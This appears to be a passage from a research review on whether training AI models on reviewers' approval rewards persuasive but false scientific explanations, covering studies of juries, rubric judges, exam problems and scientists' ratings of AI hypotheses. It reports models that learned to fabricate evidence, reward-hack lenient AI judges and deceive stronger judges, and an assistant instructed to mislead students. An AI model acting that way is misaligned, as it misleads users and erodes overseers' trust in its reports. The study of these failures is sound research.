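This formula has no term that rewards lying, and honest tactics such as logical argument also tended to move the juror. But inventing evidence was among the tactics most strongly associated with a large change in belief. The trained 4-billion-parameter model invented evidence in 73% of games against a neutral juror, who started with a 50% belief in guilt, and in nearly all games against a stubborn juror, who started at 10%. This behavior carried over to selling houses and giving nutrition advice, which were not part of the training.

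To test whether the model could tell that its claims were invented, the researchers took fabricated claims from different stages of training and asked the model, at each stage, whether those claims were accurate facts about the case. As training went on, the model got worse at recognizing the same fabrications, and it did worse still when asked in the middle of prosecuting the case. It could recognize some of the claims as false, so the fabrications were a mixture of deception and honest error. A developer who looked only for deliberate lies would miss the fabrications that the model believed.

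Three kinds of remedy had very different results. One was telling the model which tactics were acceptable, with or without training on examples of honest persuasion. This helped at first, but the improvement faded once training rewarded belief change again, and the model sometimes used tactics that it had just identified in its reasoning as prohibited.

Teaching the model to detect fabrications made it almost perfect at the task, but hardly changed how often it used prohibited tactics. If this holds for explanations, a model that can point out the weak step in a mechanism may still include that step whenever doing so pleases the reviewer.

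Penalizing prohibited tactics worked best. The researchers subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each one, so a tactic was worth using only if it raised the juror's belief by more than 30 percentage points. The penalty cut prohibited tactics per game by 55–57%, or by 60–72% when combined with examples of honest persuasion from a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini. Persuasion still improved, but less than without the penalty. Coercive tactics fell more than distortions of the facts. This is discouraging for explanations, where distortion is the main worry.

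The same model acted as the juror, identified the prohibited tactics during training and counted them afterwards, so some of the apparent improvement could come from fabrications that it no longer detected. The study shows that a persuasion reward can teach a model to fabricate, but no people read the arguments, so it doesn't show that human experts would believe the fabrications.

### Training on judgments of scientific answers

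Experiments with scientific questions come closer to the engineer's case. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained small models to answer medical and science questions. An AI judge checked each answer against a list of criteria written for that question, and in their data the reward was

total weight of the criteria judged met / total weight of all criteria.

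For the slowing catalyst, the criteria might include explaining how deposits lower the rate and naming evidence that would distinguish them from sintering.

The researchers trained with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. As a check, they had three leading models mark the same answers. Every 25 training steps, they calculated the share of the training judge's newly accepted criteria that all three checking models rejected. Under the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% for medicine and from 63% to 75% for science. Under the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

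The judges made three kinds of mistakes. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, filled in claims that the answers never made, or accepted answers that were on the right topic but missed the specific point. In the last case, a judge might credit an answer for distinguishing deposits from sintering when it had only mentioned both. The stronger judge made far fewer mistakes, but the three kinds occurred in similar proportions.

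A stronger judge solved only part of the problem. Judges working without the criteria preferred the original model to the one trained with the stronger judge. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Answers met the criteria mostly by containing certain things, so a model could gain reward by adding material even if some of it was wrong. This resembles the bias towards detailed explanations, although here the criteria called for much of the detail.

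The three checking judges are also language models, and their agreement does not establish what is true. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that some models trained against one AI judge learned to earn high scores from a separate, stronger judge by deceiving it.

Other researchers have trained models to propose research ideas. *Debate as Reward* (2026) used an AI judge's verdicts as the reward, and tried more than fifty ways of prompting the judge after finding many forms of reward hacking. In one form, the judge compared the published abstract with an idea it had generated itself, instead of the model's idea, and rewarded the match. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trained a judge on signals such as citations, then trained another model to propose ideas that the judge predicted would have a high impact. Neither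 paper tested whether a proposed mechanism was true, and a false explanation can attract many citations.

No published experiment appears to have trained a model on reviewers' judgments of mechanistic explanations and then compared its explanations with known mechanisms, but the parts for such an experiment exist. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a training environment in which researchers give an AI judge a known bias and watch for when a model begins to exploit it. In an experiment on explanations, the bias could be a preference for single causes or unbroken causal chains. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026) introduces a benchmark of mechanisms from 14 scientific fields that could help score the results.

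To test the inference from the reading experiment, researchers could simulate catalysts so that they would know whether coke or sintering had slowed each one. They would train copies of the same model on reviewers' approval under four conditions, with the particle sizes visible to the reviewers, to the model, to both or to neither. The model would need to be allowed to answer that the curve doesn't settle the question. Some cases should include enough evidence to identify the cause. Otherwise, a model could look honest by always declining to choose.

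Chemists who took no part in the training would then judge explanations the model wrote before and after it. If the inference is right, training should make false explanations more common and more convincing when neither the model nor the reviewers can see the particle sizes, and much less so when both can. If the model instead learned to ask for the particle sizes, and reviewers rewarded it for asking, the inference would be wrong for this kind of question.

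## Experiments that show people correct and incorrect AI explanations

Several simpler experiments have tested readers on AI explanations for questions with known answers. They provide evidence about whether false explanations fool reviewers, although most of the readers were students or members of the public. They provide little evidence about the effects of training, because the researchers usually told a model to defend a given answer rather than comparing models before and after approval training.

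### Eight exam problems

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. They recruited high school graduates, who could follow a solution but probably couldn't produce one. Each person judged eight AI answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

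Each of five groups had 25 people. The first saw only the answer. The second also saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it generates before answering, and the third saw a summary of that trace. The last two groups saw explanations that a second model wrote afterwards. For one group, this model argued that the answer was right, and for the other, it gave arguments on both sides.

The paper reports accuracy, the share of judgments that were right, and recall, the share of correct answers that people accepted. Since half the answers were wrong,

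accuracy = ½ × recall + ½ × (1 − false-acceptance rate),

which rearranges to

false-acceptance rate = 1 + recall − 2 × accuracy.

For people who saw only the answer, this gives 1 + 0.609 − 2 × 0.538, or about 53%.

| What readers saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 61% | 53% | 47% |
| One-sided explanation | 75% | 58% | 44% |
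| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 42% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 44% |
| Arguments on both sides | 68% | 47% | 41% |

The paper also directly reports the share of wrong answers accepted, and those figures are within two points of the derived ones. The reported share was 54% with or without the reasoning trace.

Palod and colleagues write that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust, but by their definition, false trust was highest among people who saw no explanation. A one-sided explanation led people to accept a few more wrong answers but many more correct ones, so a smaller share of the answers they accepted were wrong.

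Even the increase in accepted wrong answers is uncertain. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgments, so the difference between two percentages has a 95% margin of error of roughly 14 points. The false-acceptance rate was 5 points higher with the one-sided explanation, which is compatible with anything from a 9-point fall to a 19-point rise. The largest gap, 11 points between one-sided and two-sided explanations, could also be chance. The real margins are probably wider, because each person made four judgments and some people are more trusting than others. Reliably detecting a 5-point difference would take nearly 400 people per condition.

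The effect is clearer for correct answers, which people accepted 15 points more often with a reasoning trace than without one (margin of error 13 points). The likelihood ratio rose from about 1.1 with the answer alone to 1.4 with a trace, and was also 1.4 with arguments on both sides. This fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that reasoning traces are persuasive but not informative. Still, a ratio of 1.4 is very weak evidence and would raise the probability that an answer is right from 50% to only 58%.

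The explanation ratings are more worrying for approval training. In 83% of cases, readers said the one-sided explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 57% for the trace. But a different model wrote the one-sided explanation after being given the answer and asked to justify it. Readers accepted 87% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful. Yet they judged 56% of the answers correctly when they found the trace helpful, compared with 67% when they didn't. A developer who trained on these helpfulness ratings would reward explanations that made readers more likely to accept answers without helping them judge those answers more accurately.

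### Making a wrong answer look right

In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) call an explanation adversarially helpful if it makes a wrong answer look right. For each of 500 commonsense questions, they picked a wrong answer only slightly worse than the official one and told models to convince an audience that it was "definitely correct". Paid raters then scored from 1 to 5 how convincing the answer was, with and without the explanation.

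GPT-4's explanations raised the average score from 2.96 to 3.53. The increases for Claude (3.66 to 3.72) and GPT-3.5 (3.74 to 3.84) were very small, though statistically significant. Scores without an explanation should have been similar for all three models because raters were judging the same kind of answer, but they ranged from 2.96 to 3.74, a larger difference than any of the explanations made. GPT-4's explanations may have had a larger effect partly because their raters started out more sceptical.

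Some of the answers counted as wrong were also defensible. For example, one question asked what the government sometimes has too much of, and "trouble" counted as wrong. Someone persuaded to accept that answer has made a much smaller mistake than someone persuaded to believe in a mechanism that doesn't exist.

Ajwani and colleagues also had a model label the persuasive strategies in the explanations. For the commonsense questions, 67–79% of explanations presented evidence selectively, and 79–90% stressed the chosen answer's advantages over its rivals. GPT-4 built a detailed scenario in 63% of its explanations, about twice as often as the other two models. Analogies appeared in at most 3%. The study did not vary these strategies one at a time, so it cannot show which ones persuaded people.

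*Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) tested how arguments written by GPT-4o affect people's ratings of both correct and wrong answers. The researchers collected 3,000 ratings of answers to 100 everyday questions, on a scale from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Arguments in favour of an answer raised the ratings of wrong answers by almost half a point but, surprisingly, lowered those of correct answers by 0.26 points in one set of questions and 0.44 in the other. The researchers suggest that when readers see an obvious answer defended as "plausible", they may infer that it is only plausible.

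The correct answers still scored higher, but their lead fell from 1.76 points to 1.03 in one set and from 1.94 to 1.05 in the other. Arguments on both sides also reduced the lead, to 0.97 and 1.46 respectively. The exam problems suggested the opposite about two-sided explanations, perhaps because people who are nearly guessing can benefit from hearing both sides. These readers already knew the answers, so the arguments may have made them doubt a sound judgment. However, the ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so differences between the raters could account for some of the change.

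Palta and colleagues gave 17 language models the same task. A favourable argument raised the models' ratings of wrong answers by 0.8 to 1.0 points, about twice as much as it raised people's. If an AI judge used in training reacts similarly, it will reward favourable arguments for wrong answers even more than human reviewers would.

The style of an explanation also matters. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, showed more than 200 people sound explanations of correct answers and misleading explanations of wrong ones, varying the reasoning, evidence, tone and layout. People trusted the two almost equally, which shows that they could barely tell them apart. The misleading explanations worked best when they combined citations or statistics with a neutral tone and the kind of reasoning normal in the field, which is how most scientific explanations are written. Showing that the misleading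 explanations raised trust would require comparing them with wrong answers given without any explanation.

### Talking people out of a correct answer

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. Psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions, half of them about physics. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to make things up. In the third of four experiments, with 420 students, the model argued for the wrong answer to the last of the five, which was the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average).

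After talking with the assistant for up to five minutes, 42% of students switched to the wrong answer. Of those who saw only a one-line message from the assistant saying that the wrong answer was correct, 17% switched. The model's arguments therefore misled many students who would not have switched on its word alone.

This 25-point difference is far larger than the 5-point rise from one-sided explanations of exam problems. The model could respond to each student's objections and invent support as it went along, while the exam explanations were fixed texts. The exam takers also accepted more than half of the wrong answers when they saw no explanation, which left less room for explanations to raise that rate.

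Feedback made students much less likely to follow an assistant that had been wrong. Some students had an assistant that argued for the wrong answer on all four earlier questions. On the last question, 21% of those who had learned the correct answer after each conversation still followed the assistant, compared with 48% of those who had not. The 48% was no lower than the 38% who followed an assistant with a perfect record. An engineer who never gets the particle sizes back from the microscope is like the students without feedback, so a model could give that engineer one wrong mechanism after another without losing credibility.

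### Predicting the model instead of the world

Some researchers have found that a model's explanations do help readers with a different task, predicting how the model would answer a related question. In Hong and Roth (2026), *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 people read a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted GPT-4's answer to a variation of the question. They were right 61.4% of the time without the model's explanation and 63.4% with it. A two-point rise on 700 predictions could easily be chance. Participants' confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

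Some explanations made readers' correct predictions of the model's answers worse. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, one reader concluded that the model would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth call such explanations persuasive without being diagnostic, because the detail that caught the reader's attention did not determine the model's next answer.

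The strongest evidence in favour of explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, who tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. For example, a model might diagnose heart disease in one patient and explain why, and a second model would predict its diagnosis for a patient of a different age. The benefit of the explanation was

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

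If explanations raised the accuracy of predictions from 80% to 85%, they would remove a quarter of the errors (0.05/0.20). The actual reduction ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack.

For 5–15% of the explanations, depending on which model wrote them, all five of the models making predictions got the answer wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

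These results concern faithfulness, because the score depends on whether a prediction matches the model's answer, regardless of whether that answer is true of the patient. An engineer could correctly predict a model's verdicts on the next ten reactors even if all ten verdicts were wrong. Faithfulness can help indirectly, because an engineer who learns the model's real rule can object to it if they know enough to see where it fails. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, the readers were language models, so the benefit may not carry over to people.

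### When knowledge protects a reader

People who aren't experts can partly distinguish a true argument from a false one when they know something about the question. In the first two experiments by Jones and colleagues, each student began with a question they were very confident about. When the model disagreed, it persuaded 84% of the students who were wrong but only 57% of those who were right. On the final questions, where students had little confidence and were close to guessing, the model was as persuasive when it argued for the wrong answer as when it argued for the right one.

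Familiarity had a similar effect on the exam problems. When people said they knew the answer immediately, 21–33% of the AI answers they accepted were wrong, depending on the condition, compared with 44–54% when they said they couldn't solve the problem. People who said they knew the answer judged 80% of the AI's answers correctly with no explanation and 62% with arguments on both sides. These groups are small, with about 200 judgments per condition split three ways, but the pattern fits the finding that arguments narrowed the lead of correct answers over incorrect ones on the commonsense questions.

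General education seems to help too. Fan and colleagues found that highly educated participants were more sceptical of misleading explanations and relied more on what they already knew. But even specialists may be vulnerable. The same paper cites work by Lakkaraju and colleagues in which deliberately misleading explanations of older kinds of AI model fooled experts.

Physicists easily recognized false explanations in Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), *Large language models eroding science understanding*. The researchers gave two copies of ChatGPT ten papers each from viXra, a website for scientific work outside the mainstream, and told both copies to treat the papers as authoritative without citing them. One set of papers covered gravitational waves, and the other covered the fine-structure constant, a number that sets the strength of electromagnetic forces and that no accepted theory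 has derived. Two physics professors then gave each answer to 11 questions a mark out of ten. Ordinary ChatGPT scored between 6 and 10, while the altered copies mostly scored between 0 and 2.

The altered copy correctly answered yes when asked whether the LIGO observatory had detected gravitational waves. But it explained the signals as waves in the strength of a field or in the vacuum, not in spacetime, and each physicist gave the response a 2. A reader who checked only whether the detection had happened would have found no error.

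The altered copy listed ten derivations of the fine-structure constant, based on ideas ranging from packed spheres to knots, and presented them as support for a single conclusion. The derivations give competing explanations for the same number, so they can hardly all be right. One predicts an inverse of about 136.85, while the measured value is about 137.036, which is a large error for a constant measured so precisely. Someone outside the field might see the list as ten independent confirmations.

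Collins and colleagues believe that non-experts would have trouble detecting the false answers, and the non-physicists among them report that they couldn't have done so unaided. They did not test any other lay readers. The test of experts was also easy, because the questions had settled answers and the two physicists, who had chosen the fringe papers themselves, knew what to look for. A physicist reviewing one of these answers among a hundred others might be less alert.

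Experts do much worse when the result is new to them. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), neuroscientists read two versions of a study's abstract and tried to pick the original. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Fifteen language models averaged 81%, so better performance was possible. The models tended to find the same abstracts difficult (correlation 0.75), but the experts mostly had difficulty with different ones (0.15). A second AI judge might therefore repeat the first one's mistakes, while a human expert would catch some of them. The altered abstracts were not AI explanations, and nobody had trained a model to make them convincing.

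Medicine would be an especially useful field for testing experts, because doctors increasingly consult AI models and many diagnoses can later be confirmed. Herrewijnen and colleagues describe a doctor who sees through flawed medical reasoning, but the example is hypothetical, and none of these experiments gave physicians faulty AI reasoning. A good trial would compare doctors who receive only a wrong diagnosis, doctors who receive the same diagnosis with a persuasive explanation, and doctors who receive neither. Without the first group, researchers could not separate the effect of the explanation from that of the wrong suggestion, which alone changed the minds of 17% of the students.

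An expert's advantage depends on whether the explanation conflicts with something the expert already knows. The physicists knew how gravitational waves work, so they could spot a false account, while the neuroscientists had to judge results that their knowledge did not settle. A chemist reviewing the coke explanation would recognize an impossible reaction or an implausible temperature, but could not tell from knowledge of catalysis alone whether coke or sintering slowed this particular reactor.

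## Surveys of how scientists rate AI-generated hypotheses

Scientists usually have to judge a hypothesis before anyone knows whether it is true. Surveys of working scientists can reproduce that situation, unlike experiments with exam problems, which require known answers. The surveys show what scientists approve of, and therefore what training on their approval would reward. Most can't measure how often scientists accept false hypotheses, because the researchers running them never learn which hypotheses were true.

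### Five hypotheses about each author's own puzzle

For *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), Bao, Wu and colleagues invited 112,101 authors of recent preprints (papers posted online before peer review) to rate hypotheses about their own research. Most of the preprints were in biology or medicine, with fewer in the social sciences and chemistry. An AI model extracted the research puzzle and some background facts from each preprint, and a filter discarded extracts that came too close to the authors' own hypotheses. Twenty-six language models then proposed hypotheses from the puzzle and background alone.

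Each author received five of these hypotheses, chosen to be as different from one another as possible. They rated each one from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility (how readily an experiment could test it) and probability of being true. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to study it in a new paper. After the researchers removed careless and incomplete responses, 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists remained. The survey took 15 minutes on average, so scientists typically spent less than three minutes on each hypothesis.

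Fewer than 5% of the invited authors contributed usable ratings. They resembled the others in age, citations and previous use of AI in research, but people with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to answer.

### What "probable" meant

Bao and colleagues also had AI judges rate the hypotheses, using the same definitions that the scientists saw. The definition of probability was very nearly a definition of plausibility. It included the question "How believable the hypotheses sound, based on existing knowledge or internal logic?" and the instruction that a probable hypothesis "should be intuitive".

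On the rating scale, a 5 meant a hypothesis was as likely to be true as false, and a 9 meant it was very likely true even without a test. A 1 meant it was incoherent, logically flawed and very likely false, so raters had no obvious score for a hypothesis that was coherent but false.

Before rating anything, the scientists had to pass a short comprehension test. In the question on probability, they had to choose between the claim that exercise reduces the risk of heart disease and the claim that drinking two litres of soda a day improves memory. The intuitive answer is also the true one, so the question didn't test whether they could tell an intuitive claim from a true one. A nineteenth-century doctor following the same instructions might well have rated foul air as a more probable cause of epidemics than germs.

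### What scientists wanted to pursue

To find out why a scientist preferred one hypothesis to another, Bao and colleagues compared each rating with that scientist's average, which keeps differences between generous and severe raters from distorting the result. When a scientist rated a hypothesis's probability one point above their average, their willingness to pursue it rose by 0.31 points, with the other ratings held equal. The corresponding increase was 0.13 points for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. Probability mattered somewhat more in biology and medicine (about 0.33) than in the social sciences (0.27).

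Scientists also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own. Bao and colleagues measured resemblance with a standard score for how similar two texts are in meaning, on which identical texts get 1. A rise of 0.1 in this score went with a probability rating 0.34 points higher, a feasibility rating 0.23 points higher and a novelty rating about 0.32 points lower. Together, those changes would raise willingness to pursue by roughly

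0.34 × 0.31 + 0.23 × 0.13 − 0.32 × 0.12 = 0.10 points.

Resemblance added another 0.13 points that the three ratings did not account for.

This could reflect attachment to their own ideas or knowledge they gained from doing the research. For example, a chemist whose preprint showed that the catalyst's particles had grown would be right to rate sintering above coke. Bao and colleagues did not test whether any of the hypotheses were true, so their data cannot separate attachment from knowledge.

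Scientists can reasonably prefer probable ideas when choosing what to work on, since failed experiments are expensive. A scientist who pursues a false hypothesis may also discover that it is false, whereas an engineer who accepts a false explanation for why a catalyst is slowing may replace it without investigating further.

### Harsh scientists and lenient judges

Scientists rated weak ideas harshly, so they were not approving anything fluent. The three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research), by contrast, rated almost every hypothesis in the upper middle of the scale. When the researchers told the judges to use 1s and 9s where appropriate, the standard deviation of their ratings rose by only 0.33 points.

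No judge's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any of the three qualities. When Bao and colleagues used the judges' scores to pick the more probable of two hypotheses, the pick matched the scientist's 43–55% of the time. Asking the judges directly which was more probable raised agreement to 60–61%. But their choices shifted when the researchers reworded the question in a logically equivalent way, such as asking whether B was worse than A instead of whether A was better than B.

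These judges gave nearly the same scores to hypotheses that scientists thought strong and those they thought weak, so small differences in wording could decide which hypothesis earned more reward. Leniency alone would not distort approval training, which depends only on the differences between scores.

The scientists' harsh ratings suggest that experts aren't gullible, but they don't show that the scientists can tell true hypotheses from false ones. Suppose one hypothesis in ten is true and scientists call 30% of all hypotheses probable. They might be calling 90% of the true ones and 23% of the false ones probable, which gives a likelihood ratio of nearly 4. Or they might be calling 30% of each probable, in which case their approval is no evidence that a hypothesis is true. The ratings would look equally harsh in both cases, so a survey can't distinguish them without data on which hypotheses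 are true.

The scientists knew that AI models had written the hypotheses, which may also explain some of their harshness. The consent form warned that some hypotheses might be intentionally weak, and the invitation mentioned that some people in a pilot study had found only plausible but vague sentences. In that pilot, 241 of 400 scientists were at least content with the hypotheses, and the rest described them as superficially plausible but lacking substance. Many experts therefore do notice when an idea is merely fluent, though a vague hypothesis is easier to catch than a precise but false one.

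Senior scientists were more reluctant to pursue the hypotheses. The most-cited scientists in a field were about 0.16 points less willing than the least-cited scientists who gave the same ratings. The gap was largest in the social sciences, at 0.51 points, compared with about 0.06 to 0.12 in the other fields.

This reluctance doesn't seem to come from better detection of bad ideas, because the probability ratings did not differ detectably with seniority. If a reviewer who accepts 80% of true hypotheses and 40% of false ones began turning down half of everything they would otherwise accept, those rates would fall to 40% and 20%. They would accept fewer false hypotheses, but the likelihood ratio would still be 2.

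### Hypotheses that an effect is absent

The survey's title refers partly to the models' tendency to leave out hypotheses that an expected effect is absent. Such hypotheses appeared in 0.8% of papers, and every model proposed them less often. In 90.6% of the cases where a paper proposed one, no model did. Choosing between mechanisms often depends on such claims. The chemists who studied cobalt catalysts, for example, made progress by ruling out oxidation as a major cause of decay.

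Approval training might discourage hypotheses that an effect is absent if reviewers find them less satisfying. Bao and colleagues compared three small models with versions trained further to follow instructions. In two of the three, the further-trained version proposed such hypotheses 71% and 91% less often, but in the third it proposed them 3% more often. Such training usually involves more than reviewers' approval, so even a consistent drop would not have identified the cause. The models' training data may also have contained few hypotheses of this kind, because scientists seldom publish negative results.

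Models that answer without a separate reasoning stage also tended to propose hypotheses similar to one another's. If an engineer consults four of them and all four answer "coke", the result is closer to one opinion than to four independent ones. Reasoning models varied more, and Bao and colleagues found no significant difference in variety between them and the human authors.

### A reward model of scientists' taste

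Bao and colleagues also trained a reward model on the scientists' ratings, which makes the survey directly relevant to approval training. They started with Qwen3-14B, an open language model, and gave it pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated. If the scientist rated A above B, training minimized

−log sigmoid(r(A) − r(B) − λm),

where m is the difference between the two ratings and λ controls how much that difference matters. Without λm, this is the usual way to fit the Bradley–Terry formula. The extra term pushes the scores further apart when the scientist's ratings were further apart.

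On pairs kept out of training, the reward models for biology and social science picked the hypothesis the scientist had rated higher 62–69% of the time, and 67% of the time for probability. Three leading public reward models scored close to the 50% expected by chance. Bao and colleagues calculated that independent conference reviewers agree about which of two papers is better 61% of the time, but the comparison is loose because those reviewers were judging whole papers rather than hypotheses.

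The reward model's prompt also included the scientist's own hypotheses, which a conference reviewer would not have. Scientists tended to rate ideas like their own as more probable, so the model could have gained accuracy by favouring hypotheses that resembled theirs. Bao and colleagues did not report how accurate it would be without that information. A generator trained on this reward and given the user's hypothesis might learn to reword the user's own ideas, which would be a form of sycophancy even if the user never asked for agreement.

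Bao and colleagues did not use the reward model to train a generator. A generator trained this way would learn to propose hypotheses that scientists find believable, and how many were true would depend on how well scientists judge which hypotheses are true. Suppose that, given one true and one false hypothesis, scientists rate the true one as more probable 70% of the time. A reward model that agrees with them on 67% of such pairs, with errors unrelated to theirs, would score the true hypothesis higher only 57% of the time (0.67 × 0.7 + 0.33 × 0.3).

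The extra term in the formula could also make a generator favor the majority's preferred mechanism more strongly. Suppose two in three scientists rate the coke hypothesis one point above sintering, and the others rate it one point below. The ordinary Bradley–Terry formula would make the reward for coke 0.7 higher than the reward for sintering. With λ set to 1, the value that worked best for biology and social science, the difference grows to 1.2. If a generator initially proposed each mechanism half the time, training it at β = 0.5 would make it propose coke 92% of the time with the extra term, compared with 80% without it.

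Rewarding probability alone might also push a generator towards hypotheses that scientists find believable but hard to test. In biology, medicine and social science, reward models trained only on probability ratings picked the more feasible hypothesis 41–44% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Training on all three ratings together avoided this, so a developer using such a reward would do better to include feasibility.

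### High ratings from small panels

Experts have been more enthusiastic in smaller studies, which usually introduce a new system for generating hypotheses. For *BIODISCO*, Ke, George and colleagues (2025) recruited four experts in immunology and five in cardiovascular medicine. Each group rated ten hypotheses for novelty, relevance, significance and verifiability, but not for truth. The immunologists gave consistently high scores, while the cardiovascular experts disagreed about how novel some hypotheses were.

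BioDisco revises its hypotheses to satisfy an AI critic, which scores each draft out of 20. In one example, the first draft proposed that the receptor GPR153 promotes inflammation in damaged blood vessels through a signalling pathway. The draft scored 17, and feedback from another agent called for more detail about the mechanism. The revised version added the protein CEBPB as an intermediate step and suggested links to two further pathways.

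The system had searched a biomedical database and the literature between drafts, so the new version may have contained real information. But each added link is another claim that could be wrong, and no experiment had tested any of the added links. Experts rated the revised hypotheses as more novel than the first drafts, but not necessarily easier to verify. One expert described experiments that could test the GPR153 network and thought it might lead to new treatments if the links were confirmed.

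Ke and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings measure only whether hypotheses seem novel or significant, and warn that Goodhart's law may apply to a system that refines its work against its own scores. They ran no laboratory tests, and the hypotheses they compared with later discoveries were different from the ones the experts rated.

In *HypER*, Vasu, Basu and colleagues (2025) asked clinicians and biomedical researchers to rate medical hypotheses from a small model trained to follow chains of related papers. The hypotheses averaged more than 3.5 out of 5 for feasibility and impact. On 15 examples, the human raters gave higher scores than an AI judge, so experts are not always harsher than AI judges. Some of the hypotheses anticipated recent studies, but we can't tell from a few successes how highly the experts rated the hypotheses that failed.

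In *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, S I and colleagues, 2026), five senior academics rated 25 hypotheses about what makes arguments on Reddit persuasive. They considered 88% novel and 76% worth pursuing. But the system that produced the hypotheses, ExperiGen, keeps only those that pass statistical tests on real data, and the experts saw the full design of those tests. Their high ratings are therefore weak evidence of how they would rate untested hypotheses.

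ExperiGen's tests can expose a convincing but false pattern. In speeches from the US Congress, the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" strongly predicted that the speaker was a Republican, and an earlier system accepted the pattern as a finding. ExperiGen checked whether the pattern depended on which party held the majority, found that it reversed in sessions with a Democratic majority, and rejected the hypothesis. Most uses of the phrase come from members of the majority party, and 95% of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority.

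Sengupta and colleagues also tested one hypothesis in the real world, though it was not among the 25 that the experts rated. ExperiGen predicted that web forms would get 3.8 times as many sign-ups if they were horizontally centred and had a soft shadow. A large consumer brand showed the new design to half of its visitors, and it produced 15,100 sign-ups against 3,400 for the old one, or about 4.4 times as many. This is good evidence that the redesign worked, but it does not show why, or whether the shadow mattered, because the brand changed both features at once.

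### Ratings before and after the work

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas for research on language models, some written by experts and some by an AI model. Other experts then reviewed the results without knowing where each idea had come from. Reviewers of the original proposals had preferred the AI's ideas, but after the ideas were carried out, the AI's ratings fell more than the human ones and its lead disappeared.

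This suggests that experts who see only a proposal can overrate an AI's ideas relative to human ones. It doesn't show that they accept false mechanisms. The ideas were mostly proposals for new methods, which can disappoint because they are impractical or bring little improvement, even if nothing in them is false. The study also didn't compare models with and without approval training, so it can't show whether such training widened the gap.

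There is very little direct evidence that experts rate mechanisms highly regardless of whether they are correct. The survey by Bao and colleagues collected thousands of ratings but no outcomes, and the web-form experiment measured an outcome without collecting expert ratings. Experts in earlier experiments could often tell good explanations from bad ones when the fault was visible or conflicted with something they knew. None of this evidence establishes how experts treat a coherent mechanism that nobody has tested.

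Researchers could get part of the answer by following up hypotheses that scientists have already rated. Some of the 25,139 sets of ratings must concern hypotheses that the authors' own data, or later papers, can support or refute. Researchers could then compare the ratings of true and false hypotheses, if they checked highly and poorly rated ones equally carefully. A quicker option would be to have experts rate the hypotheses in a benchmark such as *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*, which scores each proposed mechanism by whether it correctly predicts the results of comparisons withheld from the model.

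## Benchmarks that check proposed mechanisms against a known answer

The surveys of scientists mostly had no known answers to check against. Benchmark designers instead start with a known mechanism, or a fact that scientists established later, and hide it from the model. They then compare it with what the model proposes.

Comparing predictions works better than comparing wording, because two people can describe the same mechanism differently, and a false mechanism can share most of a true one's vocabulary. Coke and sintering would produce different results when the engineer burns off the deposits, so someone who knows the result can mark either explanation without considering how well it reads.

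### From a hidden mechanism to a score

*From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* applies this idea in MechHypoBench, a benchmark of 300 tasks. To build a task, the researchers turn a mechanism from a published paper into equations that link several conditions to a measurable response. They then take a real dataset that other scientists collected for another purpose and match its variables to four roles in the mechanism. In their chemistry example, the driver is the concentration of a reactant, the context is the state of the catalyst's surface, the history is the catalyst's pretreatment, and the phase is the stage of the reaction.

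The researchers use the equations to calculate a response for each set of conditions in the dataset, then add noise to imitate measurement error. The data therefore have the gaps and groupings of real observations, but the researchers know what produced the responses.

An AI agent receives part of the data and has 30 minutes to analyse it and write an explanation. The researchers replace terms that would identify the source, so the agent can't recall what papers on the subject concluded.

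A separate model, GPT-5.6 Terra, then reads the explanation without seeing the data or the correct answers. It receives descriptions of pairs of conditions that differ in one respect, such as a low and a high concentration on the same catalyst at the same stage. For each pair, it estimates from the explanation how likely the response is to rise, fall or stay the same. The agent never saw the measurements for these conditions. A separate model makes the predictions because the agent could rely on patterns it noticed in the data but left out of its explanation.

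The benchmark computes two scores from these estimates:

agreement = share of pairs for which the likeliest direction is the true one

penalty = average of −log P(true direction).

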